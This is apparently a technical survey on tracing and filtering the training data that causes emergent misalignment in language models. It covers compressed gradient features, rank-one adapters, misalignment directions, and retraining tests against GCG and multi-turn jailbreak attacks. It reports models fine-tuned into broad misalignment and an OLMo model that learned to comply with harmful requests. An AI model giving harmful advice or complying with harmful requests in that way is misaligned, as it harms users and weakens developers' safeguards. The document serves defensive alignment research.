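For 6,000 examples, the 128 × 128 LoGra features and anything that takes less space fit on an ordinary drive, leaving aside the shared matrices. With so few examples, there is little reason to choose the smallest features. The 256 × 256 LoRIF features take half as much space as LoGra's 32 × 32 features and, judging by the OLMo results, may well give a better ranking.

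### When a store saves time

Let $B$ be the time to build a store, $S$ the time to score one batch of queries from it, and $F$ the time for one pass that scores a batch on the fly. After $K$ batches, the store has taken $B + KS$ and the passes have taken $KF$. The store is ahead when

$$K > \frac{B}{F-S}$$

Computing training gradients takes most of the time in both building a store and scoring on the fly, so $F$ is usually close to $B$. For the 2.2 million OLMo examples, building LoGra's store took 68 hours on one H200 processor, and each batch of 1,000 queries then took 13 minutes. If a pass on the fly also takes 68 hours, the store saves time from the second batch onward. Five batches would take 69 hours with the store and 340 hours without it.

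The gain is smaller for a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples. With EOGP on OLMo 2 32B, computing the features takes about 25 minutes and fitting the PCA another 18, if the investigator fits it to the dataset itself. Suppose a query batch takes one minute and a pass on the fly takes 25. Then $K$ must exceed $43/24$, or 1.8, so the store is again ahead from the second batch, but after two batches it has saved only five minutes. (Both approaches need the EK-FAC curvature, so its cost cancels out.)

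The same formula applies when choosing between two kinds of store. LoRIF's larger OLMo store took four hours longer to build than LoGra's but saves about five minutes per batch, so it makes up the time after 46 batches of 1,000 queries. Few investigators will run that many, so its higher tail-patch score is a better reason to choose it.

These counts apply to a single checkpoint. A developer who traces one misalignment query, removes the top-ranked examples, retrains and traces the query again has a new model each time, so there is never a second batch of queries for the same model. Scoring on the fly then takes no longer than storing features, and it avoids the loss from compression. Storing features makes more sense for a model that stays in use while people keep finding new behaviours to explain.

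## What rank-one misalignment implies for compressed features

How much information a compressed feature loses about a behaviour depends on where in the gradient that behaviour shows up. In one experimental result, a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible, was enough to make a model broadly misaligned, so a few well-chosen numbers per example might be enough to trace the misalignment.

### The rank-one experiments

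In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues replaced insecure code with three sets of harmful text: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, they produced broad misalignment in models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using low-rank adapters at the larger sizes and full fine-tuning up to 14 billion. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also produced it with rank-one adapters. Paulo and colleagues credit *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a companion paper by Anna Soligo and colleagues, with recovering the behaviour from a single rank-one adapter.

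In a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, a rank-one adapter leaves only 8,191 numbers free to vary out of 16.8 million.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* measures how adapter rank affects misalignment. It trains Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples with adapters of four different ranks, then scores 800 answers per model to eight questions unrelated to code.

| Training method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
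|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Adapter, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | – |

The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a rank-one adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a harmful tendency the model already has. Each rank had only one run, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models with adapters gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. The pattern also depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

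### A shared direction and its limits

Soligo and colleagues also looked for misalignment in the models' activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. They subtracted average activations to get a direction that induces misalignment when added and reduces it when removed. Models trained on different datasets gave similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

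In a later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues ask why training finds this general solution when the data covers only one topic. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, being harmful in general gives a lower training loss than being harmful only on the trained topic, is more stable, and has more effect on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text. To get a model to learn the narrow version, Soligo and colleagues had to add a penalty on changes to its output probabilities.

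*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* partly supports the loss argument but also complicates it. Before fine-tuning, pushing the model's activations along the misalignment direction lowers the loss more on insecure code (slope −0.52) than on secure code (−0.37), while a random direction has almost no effect. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope shrinks to −0.004. For the three advice datasets, its magnitude is still between 0.106 and 0.150, and the dataset with the largest slope also causes the most misalignment. Attribution at the final checkpoint could therefore miss the insecure code's influence along this direction early in training.

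The direction is also less universal than it appeared from the first cosine similarities. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted it from two 32-billion-parameter models trained on a wider range of data.

| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
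| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46 even though the content stayed the same, so some of the similarity between the directions comes from format. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

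*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.90 between Turner and colleagues' three models, but all three were trained on advice datasets. Even among advice datasets, some of the similarity comes from directions in which all activations vary a lot. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* corrects for this, and the cosine between the financial and sports directions falls from 0.57 to 0.04. A feature built around the direction from one dataset may therefore work poorly for a model trained on another.

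### The case for a few coordinates

Suppose training has already produced an adapter, so the update $sBA$ is known. The derivative of example $i$'s loss along that update is a single number:

$$\langle G_i,\, sBA\rangle = \langle \nabla_B, B\rangle = \langle \nabla_A, A\rangle$$

Here $G_i$ is the example's full gradient for the layer, and $\nabla_B$ and $\nabla_A$ are its adapter gradients. Multiplying $A$ by a constant and dividing $B$ by the same constant leaves this number unchanged, so the number avoids the rescaling problem of adapter dot products. It also has no projection noise, because the direction isn't random.

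An investigator who wants more detail can keep the whole adapter gradient, which for rank one is 8,192 numbers per layer. Suppose the update direction makes up a tenth of the full gradient's length, and so 1% of its squared length, and the other 99% points in random directions. The adapter gradient captures all of the 1% but only about 0.05% of the rest, because it covers only 8,191 of the full gradient's 16.8 million dimensions. The update direction then accounts for about 95% of the squared length of the part of the full gradient that the adapter can express.

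Results will be worse with real gradients, because training fits the adapter to the strongest directions in the data's gradients, so it will also keep information about style and topic. But the calculation explains why a trained adapter could need far fewer numbers than a random projection.

*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) tried the one-number version on individual tokens. It used a public adapter that makes Llama 3.1 8B misaligned through bad medical advice, and measured how much switching the adapter on raised the probability of each of 409,330 answer tokens. This takes two forward passes per example and no backward pass, and the scores fit in less than a megabyte. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase.

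They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same text but left the highest-scoring 40% of tokens out of the loss. Its misalignment rate was 0.4%, compared with 8.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 8.0% when they left out a random 40%. Results were similar for a small Qwen model, at 0.1%, 4.5% and 6.4% in the same order.

These are large effects, but they come from one training run per condition, and the score measures support for everything the adapter learned, including how to give bad medical advice, rather than misalignment alone. The masked Llama model was also much worse at predicting unseen bad advice, with a perplexity of 12.5 instead of 6.3. High-scoring tokens tend to have low probability under the original model, so the mask removed more of the total loss than the random one did. A random mask matched on those probabilities would be a better control.

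The one-number score also depends on the choice of checkpoint. At the end of training, the adapter's total gradient is near zero, so the derivative along the update averages roughly zero over the dataset. The score then identifies examples whose loss would fall if the adapter were stronger, and these may differ from the examples that shaped the adapter during training. Taking the derivative at the original model's weights, as the token scores approximately do, avoids this problem.

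A larger problem arises if the developer used full fine-tuning and the investigator trains a rank-one adapter in its place. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with a rank-one adapter and 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning. The investigator would then be using the adapter's gradients to explain a behaviour that the developer's model rarely shows.

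### When the direction is a small part of each gradient

Without a trained adapter to indicate the direction, the investigator has to find it among everything else in the gradient. Suppose the query gradient and a training gradient are each scaled to length 1, and the component along this direction has length 0.1 in both. It then adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to their cosine. A random projection to $k$ coordinates adds noise of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is still as large as this signal at $k = 10{,}000$. Ordering pairs of examples reliably takes tens of thousands of coordinates, as the earlier table showed for a cosine of 0.01.

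The number of coordinates needed rises quickly as the component shrinks. If the component makes up a twentieth of each gradient instead of a tenth, it adds only 0.0025 to the cosine, and the noise falls to that size at 160,000 coordinates. The direction's low rank doesn't help, because a random projection affects a rank-one matrix the same way as any other matrix of the same norm.

Averaging many answers into one query can again help a lot. The table is for 440 answers, the number Paulo and colleagues used, and a training example with a tenth of its length along the direction.

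| Query | Direction's share of the query's length | Added to the cosine | Coordinates for equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.10 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 440 answers that share only this direction | 0.90 | 0.090 | 120 |
| 440 answers that also share a tone, at 0.3 of each gradient | 0.31 | 0.031 | 1,000 |

The signed weights in Paulo and colleagues' query should move the query towards the middle row. Other traits that distinguish misaligned answers, such as bluntness or brevity, will remain.

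Using more coordinates also can't remove variation that is already in the full gradients. Suppose the rest of the gradient gives cosines that vary between training examples with a standard deviation of 0.05, because some answers resemble the query in length or tone. With a one-answer query, ranking by full gradients then puts a pair of examples in the wrong order 44% of the time, compared with 45% for features of 1,024 numbers. Compression would look harmless if judged by agreement with the uncompressed scores, because the compressed ranking is almost as good as the full one, but both are close to useless.

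Nadaf measured the signal in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using two vectors. The query was the gradient of the difference in log-probability between paired misaligned and aligned answers of similar length. The other vector was the first step that Adam would take on a batch of 64 training examples.

| Source of the first step | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
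| Insecure code with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Every direction from real text scored far above the random direction, but the one from harmless chat scored higher than the one from insecure code. Ranking a mixed dataset by this score would therefore put harmless chat examples first.

A cleaner comparison pairs the same insecure code with either an ordinary request or one that presents the code as teaching material. The ordinary version pushed harder towards misalignment, in 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the score that both versions shared, or a cosine of about 0.0013. If the two training gradients are otherwise unrelated, reducing the noise in each score to that size takes more than half a million coordinates. If they have a cosine of 0.9, their errors are largely the same, so about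 110,000 coordinates are enough to reduce the noise in the difference between their scores to that size.

Single examples may well give a smaller signal, since a batch of 64 averages out some of what is peculiar to each. But it isn't clear that this small difference matters in this model. The gradients favoured the expected order, but the models' behaviour after fine-tuning, if anything, reversed it. Models trained on the teaching version were misaligned in 4.5 to 8.0% of answers, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on the ordinary version.

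If the curvature correction is only lightly damped, the leakage that Hu, Hu and colleagues describe could also mask a signal this weak. The risk is greatest when the query is far from the training data, for example when the data gives career advice and the query is about dictators.

### What PCA discards

EOGP chooses its coordinates with PCA, which minimises an average error and so can drop a direction that appears in only a few examples. The number of coordinates needed to keep such a direction depends on the direction's mean square.

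Suppose every gradient has length 1, and a fraction $f$ of them have a component of size $\alpha$ along a direction that is uncorrelated with every direction orthogonal to it. This direction is then a principal direction, and the mean square along it is at least $f\alpha^2$. The mean squares along all the principal directions add up to 1, so fewer than $1/(f\alpha^2)$ of the others can be larger. Keeping the top $1/(f\alpha^2)$ principal coordinates therefore includes this direction.

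With $\alpha = 0.1$ and every example using the direction, 100 coordinates are enough for PCA to preserve that component exactly. If only one example in 50 uses it, the guarantee requires 5,000 coordinates, and at one in 1,000 it requires 100,000. A random projection with 10,000 coordinates has a noise of 0.01 in all three cases. PCA is therefore better for a common direction but may be worse for a rare one. EOGP's curvature correction should narrow the gap, since it enlarges weak directions relative to strong ones before the PCA, but it has little effect on a direction with curvature far below the damping.

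In a dataset made up entirely of bad advice, the relevant direction is probably common. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of such a dataset caused about as much misalignment as the whole. The risk is greater in a large, mostly harmless dataset with a few bad examples. If one in 1,000 examples were bad, EOGP's sample of 10,000 conversations would include only about ten of them.

LoRIF has a similar weakness within each example, because its one pair of vectors per layer will rarely include a component that makes up 1% of the gradient's squared length.

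### Activations, weights and layers

Even if misalignment has a direction in the activations, keeping only the part of each weight gradient that writes along it may fail. In Nadaf's experiments, removing a small misalignment subspace (four directions per layer) from the activations throughout training lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, although the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradients had no effect, with a rate of 26.6% compared with 26.7%.

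One possible reason is that a weight change in another direction can still lead later layers to produce activations inside the subspace. When Nadaf instead kept only the part of the weight gradient inside the subspace, the rate was 11.5%, so that part does carry some of the effect. The two interventions aren't perfectly comparable, because the activation runs trained seven types of weight matrix and the weight-gradient runs only two. But the results are a good reason not to assume that an activation direction will also work as a gradient feature.

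Choosing layers is a related difficulty. Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, to find features that change during misalignment training. They added about 30 of these features to the activations of each of four aligned models. About a fifth induced misalignment, all of them in middle layers: layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and 31 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B. The strongest feature made 62% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, while fine-tuning had reached at most 35%.

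Features from the last four blocks alone would cover none of these layers. Vetter and colleagues showed that a change in the middle is enough, but they didn't test the last blocks, so a change near the end might also work.

Late gradients do contain some signal. Reddy and colleagues separated insecure from secure code using gradients from only the last four blocks, with an AUC of 0.604 for the misaligned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 0.865 for a misaligned Mistral Small 24B. If the scores are normally distributed, the averages for insecure and secure code differ by 0.4 standard deviations for Qwen and 1.6 for Mistral. Repeating the test with gradients from the middle blocks would show how much signal is lost by using only the last four.

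### Enough to cause it, used in training, visible in one gradient

We need evidence beyond the rank-one result to conclude either that full fine-tuning makes the same low-rank change or that each example's gradient points towards that change.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* gives reason to doubt that findings from rank-one adapters carry over to full fine-tuning. On insecure code, a rank-one adapter moved Qwen2.5-32B's activations towards the misalignment direction (cosine 0.17), while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away (cosine −0.10).

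Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused misalignment through a weight change spread over many directions. When only the strongest components of that change were kept, misalignment rose steadily with the number of components and approached the full rate only at the higher ranks. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations still cut the misalignment rate from about 21% to 10%. So the behaviour depends partly on one direction in the activations, even though the weight change that produces it has a high rank.

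Even if the total weight change lay almost entirely along one direction, the individual gradients might not. If 6,000 gradients of length 1 each have a component of 0.1 along a common direction and are otherwise unrelated, their common components add to 600, while the rest partly cancel and add to only about 77. The sum has 99% of its length along the common direction, although each gradient has only 1% of its squared length there.

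If each gradient had one hundredth of its length along the common direction, the sum would still have 61% of its length along it. But the common direction would add only 0.0001 to the cosine between two gradients, and projection noise would fall to that size only at 100 million coordinates. This is only a sketch, because real gradients change during training. Training averages over thousands of examples, while attribution has to score them one at a time, so the finished model can show a clear, low-rank effect even if the signal in each example is very weak.

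### The experiment that would decide

The direct test would vary the adapter's rank and the projection dimension in the same experiment. An investigator could train on one bad-advice dataset with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 and with full fine-tuning, then rank the examples using features compressed to 256, 2,048, 16,384 and 131,072 dimensions and using uncompressed gradients. For each ranking, the investigator would retrain with the original method after removing the top fifth, the bottom fifth or, as a baseline, a random fifth.

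With 12 training runs per condition, this takes 132 runs for each training method and 660 in total. Rankings that remove nearly the same examples can share their runs. Each run should also include a test of how well the model learned the narrow task, because removing the examples that teach bad advice most effectively might reduce misalignment even if the ranking identifies nothing specific to misalignment.

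If a low-dimensional effect needs few coordinates, the results should stop improving at a small projection dimension for every training method. If the signal in each gradient is weak, the results should keep improving up to tens of thousands of coordinates, and perhaps further for full fine-tuning. If the results are poor at every size, even with uncompressed gradients, the investigator needs a better query or a different score.

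With 440 answers per run and a misalignment rate near 45%, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about one percentage point, before counting variation between training runs. The test could therefore detect a compressed ranking that loses most of a five-point effect, but not one that loses a fifth of it.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* varies the rank but doesn't attribute the behaviour to examples. Reddy and colleagues varied the projection dimension on a mathematics task. Paulo and colleagues retrained after removing examples, but used rank-32 adapters and 256 projected numbers per module. For a model with 32 blocks of seven linear layers, that is about 57,000 numbers per example, enough to order most pairs correctly even when the signal is only 0.01. Repeating their removal test with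 about 1,000 numbers per example would be a low-compute first step, since the attribution needs no new adapters.

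## Retraining and detection tests on data that causes misalignment

Several teams have used compressed gradients to rank data that makes models misaligned. Some checked their rankings by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining, while others measured only detection AUC.

### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad advice, with rank-32 adapters on all the linear layers. They took each example's adapter gradient at the final checkpoint, projected it to 256 numbers per module and computed its cosine similarity with the query gradient. They also scored the examples with EK-FAC. An answer counted as misaligned if the judge scored it below 3 out of 9. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers as aligned.

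The table gives the results for career advice, where each filter removed 20% of the examples before retraining.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence scores | about 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

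Removing examples at random has little effect on misalignment, so the dataset contains more bad advice than it takes to misalign the model, and the mix of remaining examples matters more than their number. Scores for single examples can't capture this group effect.

The lowest-scoring examples give milder bad advice than the highest-scoring ones, which helps explain why the rate rises without them. In one low-scoring example, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced Scrum certifications and is referred to a free beginners' course. A high-scoring example tells someone to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency.

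On all three datasets, EK-FAC produced only a slightly larger gap between removing the top-scoring and bottom-scoring fifths than cosine similarity did. Paulo and colleagues therefore used cosine similarity, which is much faster, for ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. In all ten, removing the top fifth left the model less misaligned than removing the bottom fifth did, though the gap was sometimes smaller than for OLMo.

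The ranking has a larger effect when the model trains on only a small part of the data. Compared with models trained on a random tenth, models trained on the top tenth were about 20 points more misaligned, and models trained on the bottom tenth were about 20 points less. Between these extremes, misalignment mostly fell as the score fell, so the ranking also helps predict misalignment for data in the middle.

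When the team repeated examples to keep the number of training steps roughly constant, training on the top 1% (59 examples) produced most of the misalignment caused by the full dataset, while training on the bottom 1% barely raised the misalignment rate.

Some simple explanations don't fit the results. Selecting examples by answer length or training loss had little or no effect on misalignment, and repeating examples to make up for the removed fifth hardly changed the results. Paulo and colleagues also built the query from only 22 of their 44 questions, and the ranking worked about as well on the full set, so it can't depend much on including the test questions in the query.

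Training on the bottom fifth also lowered misalignment on the narrow topic, from about 95% to just under 80%. The scores may therefore partly reflect how effectively each example teaches bad career advice, and broad misalignment may fall because the model has learned less of everything in the dataset.

### Comparison with harmfulness classifiers

WildGuard scores an example from its text alone, which takes much less computation than a gradient. It was a weak filter on uniformly bad advice. Still, when Paulo and colleagues trained on separate tenths of the data, WildGuard's ranking also put the tenths roughly in order of the misalignment they caused, though usually with a smaller difference between one tenth and the next. Its probabilities weren't calibrated for this task, so a better classifier might close some of the gap.

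In the equal mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard labelled every example in its top and bottom fifths correctly, while EK-FAC got 96% right. Removing WildGuard's top fifth leaves a dataset with 37.5% bad advice, and removing EK-FAC's leaves about 38.5%. But the models trained after EK-FAC filtering were slightly less misaligned, so it seems to matter which bad advice remains. The difference is small, and a classifier is still the obvious first filter for a developer whose dataset mixes good and bad examples.

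Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate the examples in more detail, for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence scores were moderately correlated with wrongness and overconfidence, but selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by gradient-based EK-FAC scores.

An earlier study by Louis Jaburi and colleagues had a similar result. According to Quirke and colleagues, it used the Bergson library to filter data by attribution scores, which reduced emergent misalignment at least as much as WildGuard did.

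### Separating insecure from secure code

Insecure code looks much like secure code, so it can be harder to spot than bad advice. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients can be used to tell the two kinds of code apart. They used the Qwen2.5-Coder 32B model that Betley and colleagues had misaligned, and a Mistral Small 24B model from a reproduction of that experiment. They collected each model's answers to questions unrelated to programming and kept those that Claude 5 Opus judged clearly misaligned. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure examples by average gradient similarity to those answers. The gradient features came from SimpleLoRIF, which covers only the last four blocks.

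The table shows how well the scores separated the two kinds of code, as an AUC.

| Model that computed the gradients | Answers from the same model family | Answers from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, misaligned | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, misaligned | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, before fine-tuning | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.535 |

When each model's own answers are the query, the scores separate insecure from secure code well for Mistral but weakly for Qwen. If the scores for the two kinds of code are normally distributed with the same spread, insecure code would make up 78% of the top-scoring half of the 12,000 examples for Mistral and 57% for Qwen, compared with 50% by chance.

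Reddy and colleagues take the higher scores after fine-tuning as evidence that gradients link insecure code to the harmful answers. Both kinds of example are code, so a difference in format can't explain the result. But the misaligned models were trained on the insecure examples and not the secure ones, so the scores may partly reflect which examples the model has seen. Insecure examples held out of fine-tuning would be a useful control, because familiarity could not fully explain the result if they also scored above secure code.

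The test involved no retraining, so it can't show whether the highest-scoring examples contribute most to misalignment.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues did retrain models in a second experiment, which used ordinary data. Fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can weaken a model's refusals, and content filters have little to detect in such data. The researchers took Tulu 3, a widely used instruction dataset with 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a collection of safe and unsafe replies. The remaining data is called SafeTulu.

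Computing all the gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. If the features cover the seven linear layers in each of the last four blocks, each example needs 1,792 numbers, and the whole dataset takes up 3.4 GB in half precision.

The team fine-tuned four larger models on SafeTulu and on four other versions of the data. They then attacked each model with GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

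| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random fifth removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Fifth removed by a language-model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Fifth removed by an earlier gradient filter | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

The judge, Qwen 3 8B, rated how unsafe each example's text was. The earlier gradient filter, from a 2024 paper by Luxi He and colleagues, scores examples by their similarity to harmful answers minus their similarity to safe ones.

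SafeTulu did best on every model, although on Llama 3.1 8B its lead over the judge was small relative to the standard errors. It also had the lowest attack success rate, by two to four points, under ActorBreaker, which spreads a harmful request over several conversation turns. Scores on general, coding, mathematics and medical benchmarks were mostly close to those of models trained on all the data.

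These results show that very small features can be enough for a useful filter when the dataset is large and varied. They concern resistance to attacks, so they don't show that the method would reduce emergent misalignment.

The filter probably removed some examples because of their form. In two multilingual parts of Tulu 3, it removed English conversations more often than conversations in other languages. The unsafe answers are also in English, and Kim and colleagues showed that gradient similarity can depend strongly on an answer's form. A match in language is therefore a simpler explanation than the one Reddy and colleagues suggest, which is that Tulu 3 may be unusually clean.

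Other patterns are harder to explain this way. In one mathematics subset, the removed examples contained Python error messages 1.71 times as often as those that remained. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of the examples in each of three mathematics subsets, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% to 19.4%. Nobody has tested whether failed code or any of the other patterns weakens refusals. An experiment could remove only the examples with error messages, retrain and repeat the attacks.

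### Why removing more data made things worse

Reddy and colleagues varied the share of data they removed for Llama 3.2 1B. The table again gives the percentage of successful GCG attacks.

| Share removed | Language-model judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

At 40%, the gradient filter's benefit disappears. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a filter removes harmful examples first and, once it runs out of them, starts removing examples that support safety. On this view, the gradient filter finds about twice as many harmful examples as the judge, since its benefit lasts until 20% and the judge's lasts until 10%.

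The examples in the removed fifth of the data support part of this explanation. Tulu 3 includes two sets of adversarial and harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, intended to teach the model when to refuse. The gradient filter removed 39% of the first and 41% of the second, about twice its overall rate, including plain refusals of harmful requests. A refusal can have a gradient similar to that of an unsafe answer because both follow the same kind of prompt. Removing twice as much data would probably remove many more of these refusals.

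But the sweep didn't include random removal at 40%, so some of the rise may come from training on less varied data. A developer could reduce the first risk by exempting known safety examples from the filter.

### Using another model's scores

SafeTulu's scores worked in three model families, even though none of the four trained models was the same size as the model that produced the scores. Paulo and colleagues found much less agreement between models. Rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and some correlations were negative on career and education advice. Rankings from two fine-tuning runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

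In the retraining tests, scores from one model still helped filter data for another. Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the top-scoring fifth usually gave different results from removing the bottom fifth, but the difference was smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same was true when they retrained Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B.

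Scoring with a model from the same family didn't reliably help. Within Qwen 2.5, the 14-billion-parameter model's scores were most useful for the 7-billion-parameter model, but even there they recovered only about half the gap.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare borrowed scores with different alternatives. Reddy and colleagues compared them with random removal, a judge and an older gradient filter. They never filtered Tulu 3 with scores from the model they were about to train, which might have worked even better. Paulo and colleagues did compare borrowed scores with the model's own, and the model's own generally worked better.

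The datasets also differ in how varied they are. Tulu 3 ranges from arithmetic to requests for help with crimes, and any language model will have very different gradients for these. The advice datasets are uniform, so a ranking depends on small differences, where models' scores are more likely to differ. Suppose each model's score is the sum of a part that all models share and an independent part of its own with a standard deviation of 1. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 3, as it might in a varied dataset, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9. If the shared part's standard deviation is 0.7 and each model's own part is unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.33.

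Reddy and colleagues give a related explanation. Similarity to unsafe answers is a fairly direct signal, but the link between insecure code and harmful answers on other topics is indirect and may depend more on the particular model and how far it has been trained. Their code experiment supports this. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was good enough for SafeTulu, but a Qwen coding model of about that size couldn't separate insecure from secure code at all before any misaligned fine-tuning.

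Using another model's answers as the query can reverse the ranking. Misaligned Mistral separated the two kinds of code almost as well with Qwen's answers as with its own. But misaligned Qwen, given Mistral's answers, had an AUC of 0.247, so it gave secure code the higher score in about three comparisons out of four. Removing the top-scored examples would then have removed mainly secure code. For emergent misalignment, the safest approach is to compute the gradients in the affected model, with that model's own answers as the query.

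### Activations instead of gradients

Kowal and colleagues looked for a better query and faster scores. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the loss on an answer with the strength of a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as evil. This strength is $v \cdot a(x)$, where $v$ is the direction and $a(x)$ is the activation at one layer for a test input $x$. The rest of the influence function stays the same, including the inverse Hessian and the gradient of each training example.

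This takes as long as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues derive faster approximations from it.

1. Ignore the curvature, and ignore how the parameters connect the test input's activations to those of the training example. The score becomes $-v\cdot\nabla_a\ell_i$, which measures whether the training loss pushes example $i$'s activation along $v$.
2. Replace that gradient with the difference between two activations, one for the training answer $y_i$ and one for the answer $y_i'$ that the model would have given itself. The score, called Projection Difference, is $v\cdot[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')]$.
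3. Drop the model's own answer as well. The result, Vector Filter, is $v\cdot a(x_i,y_i)$ and needs only one forward pass.

These steps discard a lot, so the derivation explains where the scores come from but doesn't guarantee that they agree with influence. The scores are, however, faster to compute. The times below are for 1,000 training examples and exclude computing the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Time |
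|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | 57 s |

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They then filtered the data, retrained the models and had a judge score how evil or sycophantic the answers were.

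For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The fast methods beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets, where the training text resembles the test answers. They were less reliable on the mathematics data, where Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Wrong arithmetic doesn't look evil, so its activations may be only weakly aligned with the evil direction even if training on it changes the model's character.

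Ordinary influence functions might have done better with a different query. Kowal and colleagues used either the single answer or the five answers that showed the trait most strongly. Paulo and colleagues' query has signed weights, which should cancel much of the unrelated content in such answers. A direction such as $v$ may provide a similar contrast, so part of Concept Influence's advantage may come from the contrast rather than the activations.

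Activations also did well on real preference data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a harmful behaviour that OLMo 2 7B acquired during preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers to each prompt. The model learned to comply with some harmful requests when the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri ranked 378,000 training pairs separately with an activation direction, a judge and a version of LESS with the original adapter rank and projection dimension.

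Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the activation direction and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, more than ranking by gradients or by the judge did. Scoring the data with the direction took 12 H100-hours, excluding the work of building the direction, compared with 128 for the gradients. At the smallest removal size tested, the gradients and the judge both reduced the behaviour more than the direction did.

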